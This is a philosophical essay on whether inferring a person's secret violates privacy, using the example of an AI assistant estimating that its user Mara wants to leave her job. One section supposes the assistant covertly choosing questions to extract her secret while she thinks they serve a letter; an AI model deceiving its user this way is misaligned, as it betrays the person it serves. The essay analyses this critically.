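The condition about other people's interests is more favourable to Mara. Having to avoid noticing what she wants would be a heavy burden on a friend. Having to keep its software from estimating whether users want to leave their jobs would also burden a company, but it isn't clear that this burden would be undue. On Hanin's account, then, Mara could have a right against the company that she doesn't have against her friend, even if both reach the same conclusion from the same questions.

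### Is a strong inference different from an X-ray?

Most philosophical examples of privacy violations involve looking or listening, sometimes with a device. In an example that goes back to Thomson, someone uses an X-ray device to see what is in another person's safe. Munch (2021) asks in *Don't Look* whether it makes a moral difference if the snooper gets the information from statistics instead.

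A statistical inference has the form "most Fs are Gs; this is an F; so this is probably a G". Most people who ask Mara's four questions want to leave their jobs, and she asked them, so she probably wants to leave. Unlike a clear view into the safe, this inference leaves open the possibility that she is an exception. Philosophers also dispute whether such evidence can ever justify outright belief rather than a high credence. A defender of statistical inference might therefore say that it can't violate privacy, because it never reveals the private fact itself.

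Munch disagrees. He concludes that privacy gives no principled reason to treat inferring a fact differently from finding it out directly, at least where the evidence is about equally strong. He considers whether the most influential explanations of why privacy violations are objectionable also apply when someone learns only that something is very probable. One explanation is that people may misuse what they find out. An employer who is 90% confident that an applicant has cancer can turn her down as easily as one who has read her medical file. Another is that prying disregards the norms of people's relationships, under which someone's bank balance is her banker's business but not her neighbour's. A neighbour who uses statistics to estimate it closely seems to disregard the same norms. Munch uses the term "credal privacy" for privacy with regard to other people's credences, or degrees of confidence,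 as opposed to their full beliefs.

This suits Mara's case, because we don't have to decide whether a credence of 0.9 counts as knowing her secret. But it raises a puzzle about misleading estimates. Suppose a contented colleague asks the same four questions, and the assistant gives the same 0.9 probability that he wants to leave. In one sense he has lost no privacy, because he has no such wish to discover. In another sense the assistant has learned something true about him, that on the evidence he very probably wants to leave. Munch raises the same puzzle about a gay man when the evidence wrongly suggests that he is not gay, and doesn't settle it.

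Mainz answers the symmetry argument only in a footnote, saying that a full reply is beyond his paper's scope. He suggests that the Inference Principle explains why people often object to the X-ray but not to the statistics, since an inference from legitimately obtained facts violates nothing. This would account for the intuition but doesn't answer the argument, because Munch's point is that the reasons for objecting to the X-ray also apply to the inference, whatever people's first reactions are. Mainz would have to show that how someone gets information matters in itself, apart from what the information then enables them to do. The comparison with trespass helps him somewhat, since the X-ray device reaches into the safe and an inference does not.

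The symmetry argument also helps Mara less than it may seem to. It shows at most that inferring is as bad as X-raying, and Munch accepts that which acts count as violations depends on why violations are wrong. If X-raying a safe is wrong because the viewer might misuse what he sees, then an X-ray or an estimate that certainly nobody will ever use is not wrong for that reason. Someone who thinks the unused X-ray is still wrong needs a different explanation, such as disrespect for the owner's relationships, and has to show that it covers the assistant's calculation too.

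### When one person's facts reveal another's

Waiver cannot explain why it would be permissible to draw inferences about people who have disclosed nothing. Mainz considers someone who hides his politics and has no Facebook account, but whose politics Facebook infers from those of his friends. Mainz sees no violation in the inference, because people draw similar conclusions all the time about the quiet member of an outspoken group. If there is a violation, he thinks, it lies in how Facebook got the data, for instance by inviting users to import their phone contacts without asking the contacts. But Nissenbaum sees a prima facie breach in a very similar inference even where Facebook got the list of friends properly.

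A separate question is whether the friends violated his privacy by sharing their own politics. Munch and Mainz discuss this kind of problem with an example about identical twins, Peter and Carl. Peter takes a genetic test, learns that he is predisposed to a heart disease, and posts the news online. Carl took a similar test years ago and kept the result to himself. He is furious, because anyone who knows they are identical twins can now infer that he has the predisposition too. The twins have a *privacy dependency*, a link that lets others infer something about one person from what another discloses.

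Munch and Mainz argue that people generally don't violate anyone's right to privacy by sharing facts about themselves, though they don't decide whether Peter wrongs Carl. They rely on a requirement they take from the philosopher Renée Bolinger, that a person's duties should depend only on facts she can in principle find out. Otherwise people who act in good faith will suffer for mistakes they couldn't avoid. In their example, Miles tells a friend that he is worried because his brother has been behaving strangely, and is careful not to reveal anything about his brother's health. The friend happens to have read a lot of medical papers and works out a good deal about the brother's health anyway. If Miles had a duty to prevent this, he breached it with no way of knowing. If he had kept quiet in front of a friend who couldn't have worked anything out, he would have given up a useful conversation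 for nothing. Peter's case is unusual because it is common knowledge that genetic information about one person reveals things about close relatives.

Suppose Mara's sister, who shares her flat, asks the same assistant to help her advertise for a new flatmate. If the company pools the two accounts, and the sister's request is also three times as likely if Mara wants to leave as if she doesn't, the odds that Mara wants to leave rise from 9:1 to 27:1, and the credence rises from 0.90 to 0.96. The sister has no idea what Mara has asked the assistant, so on this view she hasn't violated Mara's privacy. The argument doesn't apply to the company in the same way, because the company is in a much better position to know what it can infer. Munch and Mainz accept that those who exploit privacy dependencies may have duties that those who merely share information don't have.

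The same reasoning undermines part of Mainz's earlier case for the Inference Principle, his claim that waiving a right over some information also waives any right over what others infer from it. A person who shares a beach photo often can't know that the recipient will see signs of skin cancer in it, or will notice a missing wedding ring and guess that there has been a row. Munch and Mainz think it would be unfair to treat him as having permitted those inferences, so they conclude that sharing the photo waives only his right over the photo, not any right he may have against inferences from it. The Inference Principle could still be true, but only if people have no right against such inferences in the first place, which Munch and Mainz leave open.

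### What changes if the assistant asks in order to find out?

So far, Mara has asked her questions unprompted. Suppose instead that the assistant reaches a credence of 0.5 that she wants to leave, and starts asking its own questions to find out. While helping with a letter, it asks when her lease ends and who could take over her clients if she were ill. She assumes the letter requires this and answers. The best questions for finding out are those whose answers would be much more likely from someone who wants to leave than from someone who is content, and which don't seem to be about leaving.

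In another footnote, Mainz discusses a version of this in which Tom asks Smith about the dialysis knowing what he can conclude from the answer, and knowing that Smith is unaware of this and would prefer him not to find out. Mainz concedes that we might then say Tom got his premises illegitimately, by deceiving Smith, and that the Inference Principle doesn't apply. The principle covers only legitimately obtained information and leaves other cases open, so this doesn't make Tom's inference a further violation.

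The concession in the footnote could remove much of what the principle was supposed to permit. Tom says nothing false to Smith and only keeps quiet about why he is asking. If that is deception, so is much commercial data collection, in which companies gather dull facts to draw inferences their customers don't know about. Tim avoids the problem only because he heard about the truck before he discovered that trucks predict votes. If keeping quiet is not deception, the assistant may extract Mara's secret through any number of polite questions, provided it never lies. Mainz deliberately takes no position on what makes it legitimate to obtain information, so his principle can't settle which view is right.

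Silence about a purpose plausibly deceives when the setting suggests a different one. A doctor who asks a patient whether she smokes need not explain why, since the patient can guess. But Mara thinks the assistant's questions are for the letter, and she wouldn't have answered if she had known what they were for. If the assistant had told her it was trying to find out whether she wanted to leave, it would not have deceived her. She could have refused to answer, although a refusal would also have been evidence.

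The other views condemn the questioning more directly. Rumbold and Wilson object to any effort to deduce what one knows a person is hiding, and an assistant that chooses its questions for this purpose can't be excused on the grounds that it couldn't help noticing. On Hanin's account, Mara is harder to call careless, because she could hardly guard against questions that looked like part of the job. Munch argues that an attempt to uncover private information can be objectionable because of what it might have uncovered, even if it uncovers nothing that anyone could misuse. On that view, the questioning could be objectionable even if Mara turned out to be content.

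Suppose Mara's answers are uninformative and the credence stays at 0.5. She would still have a complaint, because the assistant misled her when it questioned her. If the credence rises to 0.9, she has the same complaint, though it may be more serious because the trick worked. It is harder to say whether she also has a separate complaint about the estimate. If she does, and it doesn't depend on the trick, she should have had it in the original case too, where she volunteered everything. But the estimate might be objectionable only because of how the assistant got it, just as keeping a bicycle is wrong if you stole it but not if the owner gave it to you.

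## Can a belief by itself wrong the person it is about?

Believing something about a person differs from deceiving her, spying on her or passing on her secrets, which are all actions. Anyone who objects to the estimate itself, however it was formed, has to explain how merely holding it could wrong her. This is easier to judge with a human believer. Suppose Mara asks her four questions one at a time over several lunches, and her colleague Leo hears them and becomes 0.9 confident that she wants to leave the firm. She would rather he didn't know. He tells nobody and treats her exactly as before.

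### Is knowing something an act?

On Thomson's view, Leo has not violated Mara's right to privacy, because looking or listening can violate that right but simply knowing something can't. Munch observes that many philosophers assume this but few have argued for it.

In *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu argue that no one has a right to privacy, which they take to be a right that others not acquire or sustain certain true beliefs about a person. In their view, moral duties plausibly concern only what the will controls. Leo can decide to listen at a door, but he can't decide what to believe once he has heard something. So he has no duty not to acquire the belief, and Mara has no right that he not acquire it. How he finds something out may still violate her rights, and so may how he uses it.

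Jan Christoph Bublitz, a critic of Persson and Savulescu, raised the examples of stalking someone and of gawking at a woman who lies naked and helpless in the street. Persson and Savulescu agree that the gawker acts wrongly, because he exploits a situation that he could not have put her in without violating her rights. They think that following someone briefly violates no right, and find it odd that the mere passage of time could create one. In their view, a state may still ban stalking, because a person who follows someone for weeks probably has plans she would object to. They compare this to restricting weapons, which people may innocently own but might use to violate rights.

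Persson and Savulescu also ask us to imagine God as Christians conceive of him, all-knowing and morally perfect. He needs no impermissible means to learn about people, and he makes no impermissible use of what he knows. If people had a right that others not know certain things about them, God would constantly violate it and so could not be morally perfect. But the idea of such a being seems consistent, so they conclude there is no such right.

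Lundgren (2021), in *Why Extending Actions Through Time Can Violate a Moral Right to Privacy*, replies with a case in which a gust of wind blows away a woman's clothes in public. A passer-by who sees her for a moment violates no right. If he keeps looking, he acquires more true beliefs about her, and she didn't consent to this by going outdoors. Lundgren concludes that he violates her right to privacy even as Persson and Savulescu define it. In a footnote, he allows that their argument might make sense for an omniscient being such as God, who can't help knowing things about us, while the passer-by can look away.

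Both sides condemn the stare, but they disagree about whether the woman's complaint concerns the looking or what the man learns. Even if he learned everything at first glance, the stare would still seem wrong, which suggests that her complaint is mainly about the looking. If so, Lundgren's example doesn't help Mara's case much, because Leo only heard what she said to him over lunch.

The argument about God is also weaker than it looks. Someone who believes in a right to privacy could say that God justifiably infringes it, as Rumbold and Wilson say of the detective. She could also say that people hold the right against one another but not against God, just as a patient may have a right that her neighbours not know her diagnosis but no such right against her doctor. The premise about control matters more because it would protect Leo even if the argument about God fails.

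### The case for doxastic wronging

*Doxastic wronging* means wronging a person by what one believes about her. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder defended the idea in an influential 2019 paper. In their main example, a man with a long history of alcohol addiction has been sober for months. A colleague spills wine on his sleeve at a party. When he gets home, his partner smells it and concludes that he is drinking again. Many people think that he could resent this belief and expect an apology for it, even if his partner never mentioned it.

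Another standard example comes from an incident in the life of John Hope Franklin. Crawford's *Wronging in Believing* discusses a version in which John is one of the first Black members of a social club that used to exclude Black people. Agnes, a white member, takes him for an attendant because most of the Black men there are attendants. Intuitively, her belief wrongs John even if she never acts on it by handing him her coat ticket.

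Basu (2021), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, illustrates three marks of a doxastic wrong with a scene from the television comedy *Grace and Frankie*. Grace reveals her belief that one of her daughters has run the family company into the ground and the other has wasted her degree. She offers to apologise for saying so, but one daughter answers that what hurts is that she believed it. The wrong is *directed*, because Grace wrongs her daughters in particular. It lies in the belief rather than in what Grace does because of it. It also depends on the belief's content, which is what Grace accepts as true about her daughters.

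Basu's explanation is that people's self-respect depends on how others think of them as well as on how others treat them. *How Can Beliefs Wrong?* (Marušić and White, 2018) draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's distinction between two stances. In the *participant stance*, we deal with someone as a person who can show us goodwill or disregard, and whom we can thank or resent. In the *objective stance*, we treat her as something to manage or cure. Marušić and White think that a belief can wrong someone by failing to show the regard she is entitled to expect. In their view, believing that people are inferior because of their race or sex is insulting even if the believer scrupulously respects their rights and never tells them.

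### Control, evidence and morality

Persson and Savulescu rely on the obvious objection to the idea that a belief can wrong someone, which is that nobody chooses what to believe. But people criticise each other for believing things against the evidence, and nobody chooses those beliefs either. Marušić and White think the real problem is that beliefs seem able to respond only to reasons that bear on whether they are true. The partner believes the man has been drinking because he smells of wine, which is evidence that he has. If it would be wrong to believe this, that isn't evidence about whether he has been drinking, so it seems to be the wrong kind of reason for a belief to respond to.

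Another objection is that morality and evidence might make conflicting demands. If the evidence strongly suggests that the man is drinking, his partner ought, on the evidence, to believe it, but on this account may owe it to him not to. One could avoid the conflict by saying that beliefs wrong people only when the evidence doesn't support them. But then the evidence already settles what to believe, and morality seems to add nothing.

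Basu and Schroeder answer both objections by arguing for *moral encroachment*, the view that the standards for justified belief already depend partly on morality. Basu traces the idea to the philosopher of science Richard Rudner, who pointed out that we need to be more confident that a drug containing a lethal ingredient is safe than that a machine for stamping belt buckles works. The worse it would be to be wrong, the more evidence we need. The partner likewise needs stronger evidence to believe that the man is drinking than that he is biting his nails. Basu and Schroeder add that a moral reason can count against forming a belief at all, much as expecting more evidence can. On their view, a belief that wrongs someone is always unjustified too, so morality and evidence never conflict. A believer also doesn't need a special power to choose her beliefs, since she responds to the moral stakes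 whenever she judges that the evidence isn't yet enough.

*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, by Enoch and Spectre, grants all of this for the sake of argument but objects that it explains too little. Suppose the partner doesn't form the belief, but her credence that he is drinking rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The man would mind this too, and for much the same reason. But moral stakes are usually supposed to affect how much evidence justifies an outright belief, and it is much harder to see how they could justify keeping a credence at 0.1 after relevant evidence has come in. Enoch and Spectre conclude that beliefs wrong people only derivatively, because of something else that is wrong. For example, the partner may have owed him a chance to explain before she made up her mind.

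One reply is to keep doxastic wronging but deny that credences can wrong anyone in this way. *Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) argues that beliefs can do so and credences can't, partly because forming a belief closes the question, whereas merely adjusting a credence leaves it open. This seems right about the partner, since a man whose partner has made up her mind can no longer expect her to hear him out. But it would leave Mara without a complaint of this kind, because she objects to Leo's estimate, which is a credence. It rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a slightly larger rise than the partner's in Enoch and Spectre's example, but he may never have closed the question.

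One could instead keep the criticism but drop the idea that anyone has a claim against the believer. Hazlett argues in *From Doxastic Blame to Doxastic Shame* that it can be fitting to be ashamed of a belief, which avoids the puzzle of how we can blame people for attitudes they can't directly control. Shame may suit Grace and Agnes, but it is hard to see what Leo should be ashamed of.

### When the belief is true and respectful

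The standard examples of doxastic wronging involve beliefs that are false or demeaning, usually both. Leo's estimate is neither. Mara does want to leave, her questions are good evidence of it, and wanting to leave a family firm is nothing to look down on. Several accounts of doxastic wronging therefore don't apply to Leo's estimate.

Schroeder's own account, as Crawford describes it, is that beliefs wrong people by *falsely diminishing* them, that is, by representing their contribution to the world as smaller or worse than it is. The sober man's partner does this when she overlooks his months of effort. Leo credits Mara with an ambition she has. Her family's belief that she is content comes closer to diminishing her, but she has worked hard to make them believe it. Crawford describes a similar case, in which a colleague undersells his part in joint work, and she doubts that he can complain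 when people take him at his word.

Moral encroachment gives Mara only a little protection. Suppose a credence of 0.85 would normally justify Leo in believing something, but the moral stakes raise the threshold to 0.95. His credence is 0.9, so he shouldn't yet believe outright that she wants to leave. But a fifth question as telling as the others would raise it to 0.96, and he would then be justified. Mara would have less of a complaint only because Leo has better evidence, even though she wants secrecy as much as before.

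The objective stance is more promising, because working out what someone hides can seem like studying her from outside. Marušić and White also argue that we are entitled by default to accept what a rational person tells us. If Mara tells Leo that she is content and he barely changes his estimate, he treats her statement more like a symptom than like something she is telling him, and she might well find that insulting. But good evidence overrides a default, and it would be odd for Mara to complain that he didn't believe a lie. We can also predict what people will do and still regard them as persons. Crawford points out that Agnes, who makes a prediction about John, might still resent him if he rebuffed her. To work out that Mara is hiding her wish, Leo has to see her as someone with reasons for wanting to go and for keeping quiet about it.

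Basu comes closest to Mara's complaint when she suggests that a true belief can carry a moral risk too. Her example is *doxing*, the deliberate publication of someone's personal details online, often to intimidate them. Basu thinks that someone who later searches for the victim's name and learns those details risks violating the victim's privacy, even though he didn't publish them. It isn't obvious that he would run this risk if the details were false. She says she isn't confident that such cases are possible.

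The doxing example has some force, but it involves a malicious publication and a person who goes looking, and Leo's case has neither. Moral encroachment also works badly when the danger is that one might be right. It makes sense to demand more evidence when a mistake would do serious harm, because the evidence makes a mistake less likely. But if learning the truth is what wrongs Mara, gathering more evidence only raises the chance of wronging her. Leo would have to stop thinking about the question while he was still unsure, which is a different duty from waiting for better evidence.

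### Judging the inference instead of its content

Crawford thinks the content of a belief can't be what makes it wrong. She adds a man called Bert to the club example. He has never been to such a club, sees John in a tuxedo, and assumes only attendants wear tuxedos. Bert and Agnes believe the same thing about John, but only Agnes seems to wrong him.

Crawford's alternative extends T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, a theory on which people must be able to justify their conduct to one another by principles. Whenever people draw a conclusion, they follow some principle about what is enough to justify it. She compares the objections people would have if everyone relied on this principle with the objections others would have to a principle that forbade the inference. If the objections to permitting the inference are stronger, the belief wrongs the person it is about.

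In John's case, general reliance on Agnes's principle would make it harder for Black members to be recognised as members and reinforce stereotypes that put them at risk. It would also show disrespect by treating race as the most important fact about them. Forbidding the inference would only require Agnes to look more carefully. The objections on each side are much more evenly balanced in the case of the sober man. He can object that the inference damages trust, but a partner who has lived through earlier relapses can object to forbidding it because she needs to recognise the signs to be able to help. Crawford thinks the example doesn't give enough detail to settle the matter.

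Her account can apply to true beliefs, so it is more useful to Mara than the others. Leo follows the principle that when a colleague freely asks people practical questions, they may infer from those questions that she wants to leave. Mara can object that if everyone did this, nobody could explore a move without revealing it, and people would be afraid to ask ordinary questions. But if people couldn't make such inferences, they would have to ignore much of what they ordinarily understand about one another. A friend couldn't conclude that someone was ill, or afraid to go home, until she said so. The objection to forbidding these inferences seems stronger than the objection to allowing them, so Leo probably doesn't wrong Mara.

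The result might be different for Mara's father, who is her employer. Suppose he reads her questions on the firm's computer system and reaches the same credence as Leo. If employers generally drew such inferences, workers would be exposed to people with power over their pay and prospects. Employers can also plan for departures without knowing which workers want to leave. On Crawford's account, then, Mara's father might wrong her while Leo doesn't, even though both hold the same true belief.

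However, most of the objections to the employer's principle concern what employers would do with the conclusion. Crawford accepts that such risks count, but holds that an inference can wrong someone even if it has no bad effects. A critic could propose a narrower principle, that an employer may draw the inference if he will never use or disclose it. Mara would have much less to object to. Crawford faces a general difficulty about how broadly to state a principle, and suggests including the features needed to explain how the person actually reached the belief. This test would leave out her father's future restraint, because it doesn't help explain how he reached his belief. The test preserves Mara's complaint, but it ignores what distinguishes an unused inference from any other, and her father could reasonably ask why his restraint shouldn't count.

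### Could there be a duty to suspend judgment?

Munch challenges Thomson's claim more directly. He argues that the considerations philosophers use to justify privacy rights sometimes also support a duty to suspend judgment about other people's private affairs. For example, if it matters that people keep to the norms of their relationships, and those norms make a colleague's plans none of Leo's business, it isn't obvious why the norms should stop him from asking about her plans but let him draw conclusions about them. On this view, Mara could have a claim that Leo suspend judgment even if he got all his evidence innocently.

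The argument relies on contested assumptions about belief. Munch accepts that people can have a duty only if they are able to fulfil it, so Leo must have enough direct control over his beliefs to suspend judgment. Persson and Savulescu deny that people have such control, and Munch admits that he offers little defence of this assumption. He also considers the objection that a belief can't be a privacy violation because privacy violations, by definition, involve acquiring evidence. He replies that, in that case, he has found a different kind of wrong and mislabelled it. That seems fair, since the name of the wrong hardly matters to Mara.

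It is less clear what suspending judgment would do for Mara. If it means only that Leo doesn't form an outright belief, he can keep his credence of 0.9, and Mara will hardly feel that her secret is safe from him. Munch himself argued that privacy can concern credences as well as beliefs, and by that standard Leo's suspension would restore very little of her privacy. If suspending judgment means returning to a credence of 0.1, Leo has to disregard four telling questions. Morality would then require him to misjudge how likely she is to want to leave. Enoch and Spectre use *ambitious* for views on which people can have a duty to believe against the evidence, and they think such views are indefensible.

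One could say instead that Leo should stop using his credence in further thought, so that he would not plan around it, draw conclusions from it or look for confirmation. Most people can do this at least sometimes, and jurors try to do something like it when a judge tells them to disregard a remark. But the duty would then concern what Leo does with the credence, not the belief itself. Munch is aware that some readers will find his conclusions excessive, and that a defender of Thomson could take them as evidence for her view. He invites such readers to find a fault in his argument or, more plausibly in his view, to revise the accounts of privacy that led to it.

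### Noticing, inquiring and dwelling

Leo might learn Mara's secret, or live with knowing it, in different ways. If it simply strikes him at the fourth lunch that she wants to leave, it is hard to see what he should have done differently. Even Rumbold and Wilson, who think inferences can infringe privacy, excuse people who can't help making them.

Suppose Leo is curious after the first lunch, when his credence is only 0.25. That evening he goes back over everything Mara has said that year and tests each remark against the idea that she plans to go. He collects no new evidence and doesn't trick her into revealing anything. He has still done something, because people can usually choose whether to pursue a question. So neither Persson and Savulescu's argument that beliefs are involuntary nor Thomson's remark about simply knowing covers his inquiry. They could still say that thinking invades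 nobody's body or property, and Mainz would permit any inference from what Leo had fairly learned. But they would then need to defend Leo's deliberate effort, which is less obviously innocent than an involuntary belief.

Basu mentions in a footnote that people can go wrong by making certain questions salient to themselves or others, and Munch thinks that privacy can sometimes require people not to inquire even in their own minds. If Leo spends the evening trying to work out Mara's secret and wrongly concludes that she is content, she could still object that he tried. Her objection seems much weaker if he reaches the truth without trying, as he did at the fourth lunch. This suggests that the attempt matters more than the belief, at least when the belief is true and respectful.

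The sober man wants his partner to keep the question open, because she might then discover that she is wrong. Mara is better off if Leo settles the question, because he has a reason to watch her while he is unsure and may lose interest once he is sure. If she objects to his continuing curiosity, a settled belief may bother her less than a credence that he keeps trying to improve.

Leo could also dwell on his conclusion long after he had stopped inquiring. Crawford describes Catharine Saint-Croix's view that people, especially those in close relationships, can owe each other certain kinds of attention and can wrong each other by failing to give it. This fits the partner who broods all evening over the smell of wine. Whether it applies to Leo depends on why he dwells on Mara's secret. She could reasonably find it disrespectful if he returns to it every day because he enjoys knowing what her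 family doesn't. If he thinks about it because he worries that she is unhappy, she might still wish he didn't know, but would have little reason to feel wronged.

This objection does not make all inquiry wrong. A friend who wonders why Mara has been so quiet is also inquiring into something she hides, and many people would think less of a friend who never wondered. The objection is stronger when the inquirer has no good reason to know the answer, or knows that she would want him to stop. It also applies more readily to the company behind Mara's assistant than to Leo, whether or not a machine's estimate counts as a belief. It may occur to Leo over lunch that Mara wants to leave, but a company that builds a program to estimate which users want to leave their jobs has chosen to inquire about all of them.

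## Does a machine's model that nobody reads take away anyone's privacy?

A company can build a program that estimates something about each of its users without any employee learning the results. Mara's 0.9 is stored in a profile that nobody opens. If people lose privacy only when somebody comes to know something about them, Mara has lost privacy only if the assistant, or perhaps the company that runs it, counts as knowing something about her.

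The best-known real case of unread information is the US National Security Agency's (NSA) bulk data collection, which Snowden revealed. NSA staff never looked at most of the data, but many people still felt that the agency had violated their privacy.

### Violating a right without taking privacy away

Munch, in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, tries to justify this feeling while keeping the access account. He assumes that a person has privacy about a fact, with respect to someone else, as long as the other person neither knows nor rationally believes it. On this assumption, unread data don't diminish anyone's privacy. But suppose Barrack hides a camera in Dough's house and never watches the footage. Barrack has learned nothing, yet he seems to have violated Dough's right to privacy.

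Munch explains this by arguing that every violation of the right involves *inquiry*. Someone inquires if she wants the answer to a question and takes steps towards getting it. A man who looks up at the sky only to stretch his neck is not inquiring into the weather. Barrack gathers evidence about Dough's home life, so he has begun an inquiry even though he never finishes it, and the same goes for the NSA. Munch and Mainz had earlier objected, in *To Believe, or Not to Believe* (2023), that anyone who thinks the right can be violated without a loss of privacy must explain what makes this a violation of *privacy*. Munch answers that inquiry is how people normally get the knowledge that takes privacy away.

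Mara typed her questions freely, whereas Barrack got his footage by hiding a camera. But the assistant has already drawn a conclusion about Mara, and nobody has drawn one from Barrack's footage. Munch counts making inferences as part of inquiry, so if anyone is inquiring about Mara, they have got further than Barrack did.

It is less clear that anyone is trying to find out whether Mara wants to leave her job. If the company built its program to find users who want to leave their jobs, it has asked a question about Mara and taken steps to answer it. But the estimate might instead be a by-product of training the assistant to give useful replies, in which case nobody wanted to know. Munch discusses a similar case from Marmor, in which Bob is playing with a new X-ray machine and points it at what he takes to be a bare wall in Mary's house. Bob isn't trying to find anything out, but Marmor thinks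 he inadvertently violates Mary's right. Munch therefore widens his account to cover steps that *could* form part of an inquiry, much as the criminal law covers negligent killing as well as intentional killing.

The wider account covers the by-product estimate, but it also covers a friend who listens to Mara over dinner. Munch can accept this because he offers only a necessary condition for a rights violation. Most inquiries violate nobody's rights, so Mara would still have to explain why the estimate violates hers.

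### The neighbour's X-ray device

On the simple control account, Mara has a complaint before anyone opens her profile. Thomson objects that, on this account, people do wrong merely because of what they could do. If a man invents a device that sees through walls, his neighbours lose control over who can look at them, because closing the door no longer stops him from watching. Thomson thinks he violates their right to privacy only when he trains the device on their house. Menges recounts a harder version from William Parent, in which the inventor has already focused the device on someone's home but refuses to look through it. This version is closer to Mara's case, because the company already holds an estimate about her in particular.

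Mainz and Uhrenfeldt reply by distinguishing two kinds of control. A person has *republican control* over information only if nobody else can get it. She has *negative control* if she can stop anyone who actually tries. They argue that only the loss of negative control violates the right to privacy. The neighbour's invention removes republican control, but negative control survives because he hasn't tried to look. They contrast him with Smith, who taps Jones's telephone while Jones is away for several months. Smith hears no conversations, but he has tried to listen and Jones couldn't have stopped him. They think Smith clearly violates Jones's right, and that the access account can't explain why.

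It is unclear how this applies to stored data. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt still count the NSA's unread database as a violation. But a database that nobody searches resembles a device that nobody uses, unless collecting the data counts as trying to get access. That is plausible for an intelligence agency, which collects data in order to have them. No employee has tried to open Mara's profile, so the answer in her case depends on whether the company tried to access her secret by running the software.

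Negative control also brings the control account very close to the access account. The two disagree only in cases like the silent telephone, where someone tries to get information and nobody can stop him, but he happens to get none. Mainz himself later argued, in *An Indirect Argument for the Access Theory of Privacy*, that a control account of this kind collapses into the access account.

Menges distinguishes losing privacy from losing the ability to prevent others' access. His idea of source control comes from the debate about free will, in which some philosophers think a man can be responsible for his vote even if a device in his brain would have forced him to vote the same way had he wavered. Menges imagines a stranger in a coffee shop who has resolved to read a man's diary by three o'clock and is too strong to stop. At five to three the man returns, says he is worried about his memory,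 and asks her to read the last entry. He could not have prevented her from reading it, but he keeps his privacy because she reads it at his request. An unused X-ray device likewise takes away people's ability to prevent others from seeing them, but not their privacy. Menges allows that they may lose other things of value, such as protection from other people's power.

He suggests we could use the standards for informed consent to decide who counts as the right kind of source. A person would have to disclose the information intentionally and voluntarily, and understand what was at issue. Mara never disclosed her wish to leave in this way, but that matters only if information about the wish has gone somewhere.

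### Is a conclusion that stays put a flow?

Contextual integrity raises the same difficulty, because a flow of information needs a recipient. The assistant received Mara's questions but has not passed its conclusion on to anyone.

Nissenbaum's Facebook example suggests that an inference can count as an information flow even if the conclusion is never passed on. If Facebook breaches a norm by working out a user's sexual orientation, then presumably Facebook is the recipient and receives the information by inferring it. The assistant's estimate would count as a flow in the same way, since the company running the assistant now has information about Mara that it didn't have from her questions alone.

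This reading works less well if the assistant runs entirely on Mara's laptop and sends nothing to the company. The software would be the only possible recipient, and it runs on a machine Mara owns, so it would seem odd to say that information about her had flowed to someone else. Under contextual integrity, then, whether the same calculation violates her privacy seems to depend on whose computer performs it.

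### Can software believe or perceive anything?

Access theorists usually say that one person loses privacy to another when the other forms a belief about her. Munch and Mainz think she can lose privacy even without such a belief. In their example, a man X-rays a woman's safe while drunk and sees a nude photograph of her. He knows that he often hallucinates when drunk, so he dismisses what he sees and forms no belief about it, but she has still lost privacy. Munch and Mainz therefore defend a *hybrid view*, on which someone has privacy about a matter, with respect to another person, if and only if that person neither has a warranted belief about it nor perceives it. Perception alone can't account for every loss of privacy, because people can also lose privacy through inference, and someone who infers a secret doesn't perceive it.

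Mara never typed her wish, so the assistant could only have inferred it. On the hybrid view, she has lost privacy to the assistant only if its estimate is a warranted belief, or enough like one. Macnish argues that people lose no privacy when computers store and analyse their information, because computers don't understand what it means. Munch and Mainz aren't sure he is right, but two of their examples make his position more attractive. In one, someone opens a diary in a language he can't read and sees the marks without perceiving what they convey. In the other, a scientist grows working optic nerves in a laboratory and stimulates them with a person's private photographs, and that person loses no privacy in any meaningful sense.

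The optic nerves are a good comparison for a camera or a hard disk, but neither example fits Mara's assistant as well. It can summarise her letter, explain a clause about notice periods and spot that two of her dates conflict. If a person could do this with a Russian document, we would say they could read Russian. Macnish could reply that the assistant handles the words correctly without understanding any of them, but he would need to explain what understanding adds. Munch and Mainz leave open whether some machines have functional equivalents of beliefs similar enough to human beliefs to affect privacy.

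### Does the conclusion have to be true?

Models are often wrong, and many philosophers hold that privacy is *factive*, meaning that only true beliefs can diminish it. Suppose 1,000 users ask the same four questions as Mara, and the assistant gives each a 0.9 probability of wanting to leave. If the estimates are well calibrated, about 900 of the users want to leave and about 100 are content. On the factive view, an employee who read and believed all the profiles would diminish the privacy of only the 900, even though he treated everyone the same way and couldn't tell the two groups apart.

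Schneider (2025), in *Can privacy be diminished by falsehoods?*, makes a similar point about medicine. An employer opens an employee's letter and reads that she has tested positive for Covid, but the test was wrong. If privacy is factive, the employer has only attempted to invade her privacy about her illness. On this view, a hacker who read hundreds of medical records would invade the privacy only of the patients whose doctors had diagnosed them correctly. A defender of the factive view can add that the employer did learn some lesser truths, such as that she took a test and that the letter reported a positive result, but these are not what she mainly minds him finding out.

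Schneider thinks this defence will satisfy people who are already convinced that privacy is factive. She would rather weaken the requirement so that a false belief can diminish privacy if it is warranted or rational, or perhaps if it comes from an authentic source. Her main reason is that a well-founded false belief can expose someone to the same treatment as a true one. She compares this with an employer who mistreats someone he wrongly believes belongs to a religious minority, which we don't excuse as merely attempted discrimination.

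This is a good reason when somebody is going to act on the belief. It is weaker when the estimate goes unused, because the estimate then doesn't affect how the 100 contented users are treated. They could still complain that the company formed a view on something that was none of its business, but the 900 could make the same complaint, and it doesn't depend on whether the view was true. Mainz finds it strange that producing a false belief about someone should violate her right to privacy.

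Probabilities cause a different problem for factive accounts. In another of Schneider's examples, a man secretly reads his partner's diary, discovers her mixed feelings, and tells her that he no longer knows whether she loves him. He has lost a belief without gaining an opposite one. The same could happen to Mara's father if he believed that she was content and then read an estimate of 0.5. He would have no new belief about what she wants that could be true or false, but he would have found out something that she was trying to keep from him.

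An account that too readily treats assigning a probability as a loss of privacy will find such losses everywhere. Pierre Le Morvan distinguishes a kind of privacy that people can lose through any attitude others take to a claim about them, including speculation. Schneider objects that she would then have diminished her colleagues' privacy just by wondering whether any of them had cancer. By the same reasoning, a model that assigns every new user a 0.1 probability of wanting to leave, because one person in ten does, would diminish everyone's privacy before they typed anything.

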